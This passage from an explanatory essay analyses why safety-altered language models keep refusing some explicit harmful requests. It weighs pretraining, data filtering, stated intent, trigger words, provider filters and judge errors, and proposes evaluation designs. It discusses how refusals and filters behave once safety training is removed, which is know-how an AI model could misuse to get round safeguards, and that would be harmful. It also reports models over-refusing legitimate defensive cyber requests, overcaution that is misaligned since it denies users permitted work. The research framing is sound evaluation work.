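By contrast, Joad and colleagues report that once their models had mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, the remaining refusals were mainly of other kinds of request. The models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated the model as a person with a body and a life, a much smaller drop than for harmful requests.

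This supports the idea of partly separate mechanisms, but contradicts the idea that the most dangerous subjects have the most durable one. It also suggests checking whether some of the 16 residual refusals are due to the form of the request rather than the harm. A harmful prompt may lack a necessary detail, refer to a missing attachment, or ask the model to act in the real world, and the model may reply that it can't help for that reason alone. If most of the eight refusals outside the explicit group are like this, they are weak evidence of what remains of the model's safety training.

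The result is less informative about the most explicit requests. Joad and colleagues grouped harmful requests under broad headings such as crime, hate speech and inappropriate content, so the average could hide a different result for a small group of CBRN or child-related prompts. They also caution that part of the fall in safety refusals was expected because of how they selected the prompts.

An evaluator could compare several altered versions of one model to test whether refusals fell uniformly or depend on separate signals. If they fell uniformly, versions with the same overall refusal rate should refuse roughly the same categories. If the signals are separate, two versions could both refuse 16 prompts in 100 but differ sharply in which subjects they refuse, depending on what each alteration affected.

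### Refusals and ignorance from pretraining

Before training as chatbots, language models learn to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Some refusals may originate in pretraining and persist after changes to what the model learned later.

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, which have only been through pretraining, on 100 harmful instructions. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just failing to follow instructions. The researchers identified refusals by searching for common refusal phrases, a method that probably missed some.

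One possible source of these refusals is text written by earlier chatbots, which is now common on the web. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 1 was trained on text from before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. In a later check, Pythia 12B, a base model with a published training set, refused 13% of the time, and 100% of the time when given an introduction describing a conversation with a helpful assistant. Because the rate can depend so much on the prompt, the exact figures for base models mean little, as Kissane and colleagues also warn.

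The results show that models can refuse requests before safety training, but the researchers didn't break those refusals down by subject, so it's unclear whether they concentrate on explicit requests. If pretraining explains the residual refusals, an altered chat model should still refuse largely the same prompts that its base model refuses. An evaluator can test this whenever the developer has released both the base model and the original chat model.

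Pretraining can also leave gaps in a model's knowledge. Many of the refusals from Llama 1 and Pythia were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", replies claiming that the model doesn't understand or can't help. These replies count as refusals, but they may only reflect a gap in the model's knowledge.

Developers can increase this ignorance by removing dangerous material from the training data. Commenters on the base-model results pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and suggested that filtering might help explain why modern base models refuse. Filtering could remove examples of people complying with harmful requests, which would make refusal the more likely continuation. Or it could remove technical knowledge, leaving a model that complies but can't give a useful answer.

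Lack of knowledge is a more plausible explanation for persistent refusals about CBRN weapons than for those about minor-adjacent content. Detailed weapons knowledge is specialised, and a developer can remove much of it without harming the model's general abilities. Writing sexual or exploitative text requires little more than ordinary language ability. If both groups of refusals persist to the same degree, lack of knowledge probably isn't the main cause. If only the weapons refusals persist, that explanation deserves more attention.

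Reading the responses may help, since an inability to answer often looks different from an objection. But a stated inability isn't conclusive, because the model may be capable of the task. A better check is to ask harmless questions that need a similar level of knowledge in the same field. A model that can't answer ordinary university-level chemistry questions probably can't help much with chemical weapons either, whatever reason its refusals give.

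### Openly stated intent

A request can be explicit by naming a dangerous subject or by saying that the user wants to cause harm. Prompts about the most serious subjects may do both, in which case a refusal that appears to depend on the subject may depend partly on the stated purpose.

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot tested each request in three framings: a harmful purpose, no stated purpose and a claim to be doing research. Models complied with 17% of requests in the harmful framing and 42% in the research framing. The technical content was the same in each framing, so the subject can't explain this difference.

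The threshold model gives an estimate of the effect's size. If every response that didn't comply counts as a refusal, a rise in compliance from 17% to 42% corresponds to a fall of about 0.75 in the refusal score. In the worked example, the explicit prompts scored 2.4 higher than the others. If stating a harmful purpose raised the other prompts' scores by 0.75, their refusal rate would rise from about 9% to 28%, still far below the 80% for the explicit prompts. Stated intent could therefore explain part of a cluster this strong, but probably not all of it. The estimate is rough because it pools 27 very different models, and the effect may be much larger in some of them.

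A model may also react to particular words instead of the purpose they express. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of similar requests without them. The difference persisted when users explained their defensive purpose or said they were authorised. Expressed as a score, the difference is about 0.7, nearly the same as the effect of purpose in the terrorism pilot.

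Most refusals must have had a cause other than this vocabulary, though the paper calls it the dominant predictor of refusal. The paper's overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the requests contained these words, and those requests account for about 38 of the 291 refusals.

To separate these influences, an evaluator needs prompts in which subject, stated purpose and vocabulary vary independently. If the remaining refusals depend on purpose, requests that state a harmful purpose should draw more refusals even on minor subjects such as petty theft. If they depend on vocabulary, harmless questions that contain the same words should also draw refusals. If they depend on subject, the refusal rate should stay high for CBRN prompts that state no purpose. An evaluator working with an existing set can at least have people label each prompt's stated purpose before looking at the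 results, then compare refusal rates between those labels within each subject.

### Filters and judge errors

The cluster may come from a provider's filter rather than from the model. In the running example, a filter that blocked eight of the ten explicit prompts would produce almost the same count even if the model refused explicit prompts no more often than others. If the model refused 8.9% of the prompts that reached it, the total would be eight blocks plus about eight refusals.

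Filters target subjects close to those in the claim. Google's *Safety settings* states that the adjustable filters for Gemini are off by default, but content that endangers children is always blocked. An evaluator who uses the default settings will see blocks mainly on the subjects that the fixed protections cover, even if the model would have answered. Google's software marks a block with a code and may return no text, so a script that counts every empty response as a refusal would count these blocks as the model's own refusals.

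To measure how much filters contribute to refusals, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to six commercial models and used the technical information returned with each response to distinguish filter blocks from refusals written by the model. A filter stopped Claude Opus 5 on 794 prompts, and the model wrote refusals to another 790. Filters stopped GPT-5.6 Sol 146 times and two Gemini models 38 and 19 times. They never stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini before they answered.

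| Prompts put to Claude Opus 5 | Blocked by a filter | Refused in writing | Filter's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 16.3% | 80.8% | 17% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 37% |
| PHTest (controversial) | 12.4% | 3.0% | 81% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless but suspicious-looking) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 74% |

Where the model itself refused few prompts, the filter accounted for most of the apparent refusals. If a model came to comply with most harmful requests but still ran behind the same filter, its own refusals would fall while the filter's blocks remained, so the blocks would make up a growing share of the total. An open model running on the evaluator's own computer has no provider filter, so a cluster of remaining refusals there must have another cause.

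Judge errors are a less likely cause of a large cluster. Suppose the model actually refuses 8.9% of explicit prompts, the same rate as in the other categories. For the measured rate to reach 80%, the judge would have to label about 78% of the compliant responses as refusals. The SORRY-Bench judge mislabeled 12% of compliant responses this way in Quan and colleagues' validation sample, which would raise the measured rate only to about 20%. But if a subject itself strongly affects a judge's labels, the error rate on that subject could be much higher than the judge's average.

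Phrase lists could also create a cluster if a model's refusal style varies by subject. Jordan found that searching for standard refusal openings gave Opus 5 a refusal rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from language-model judges, because the model often declines in a conversational tone. For GPT-5 mini, the search gave 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. If a model refused weapons requests formally and fraud requests conversationally, a phrase list would find the weapons refusals but miss many of the fraud refusals. The remaining refusals would then seem to concentrate on weapons even if the true rates were equal.

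Damage to the model can also cause false refusals. Yeo and colleagues give examples of altered models that repeated one word endlessly or wrote about an unrelated lawful business. Such replies count as refusals, even though the model didn't decline the request. If the same model also writes nonsense in reply to harmless requests of similar length and difficulty, the alteration has probably damaged its general ability.

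### Explanations that can hold together

The threshold model is compatible with most of the other explanations because it describes what happens when refusals weaken but doesn't explain why some prompts start with higher scores. Training emphasis, stated intent and pretraining could all raise the starting score. Category-specific signals could too, if they feed into a shared final stage as Yeo and colleagues propose. A uniform fall in scores is incompatible only with versions of these explanations in which refusals weaken less on some subjects than on others.

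Filters and missing knowledge don't depend on the refusal score, so their effects should persist as refusals weaken further. In the worked example, lowering the scores by 4 instead of 2 would leave fewer than two refusals among the ten explicit prompts. A filter would still block the same eight, and a model that lacked the knowledge would still be unable to answer. A cluster that stays the same size across successively more compliant versions therefore points to something outside the refusal score. A protected internal signal would also produce such a cluster, but an evaluator can test for filters and missing knowledge separately.

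Some of these explanations also have better evidence than others. Researchers have directly measured the effects of stated purpose and of filters, though in models that had kept most of their refusals. The evidence for separate internal signals comes from small models and doesn't isolate CBRN weapons. The evidence for training emphasis consists of published policies and uneven refusal rates, and no experiment covered here varies the training and counts the remaining refusals.

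Refusal counts by category from mostly compliant models would be the most useful addition. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot included two open models that no longer had their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Given the size of the pilot, the model with 89% compliance must have left about ten requests unfulfilled. The published summary doesn't include the subjects of those requests, or whether the model refused them or answered badly.
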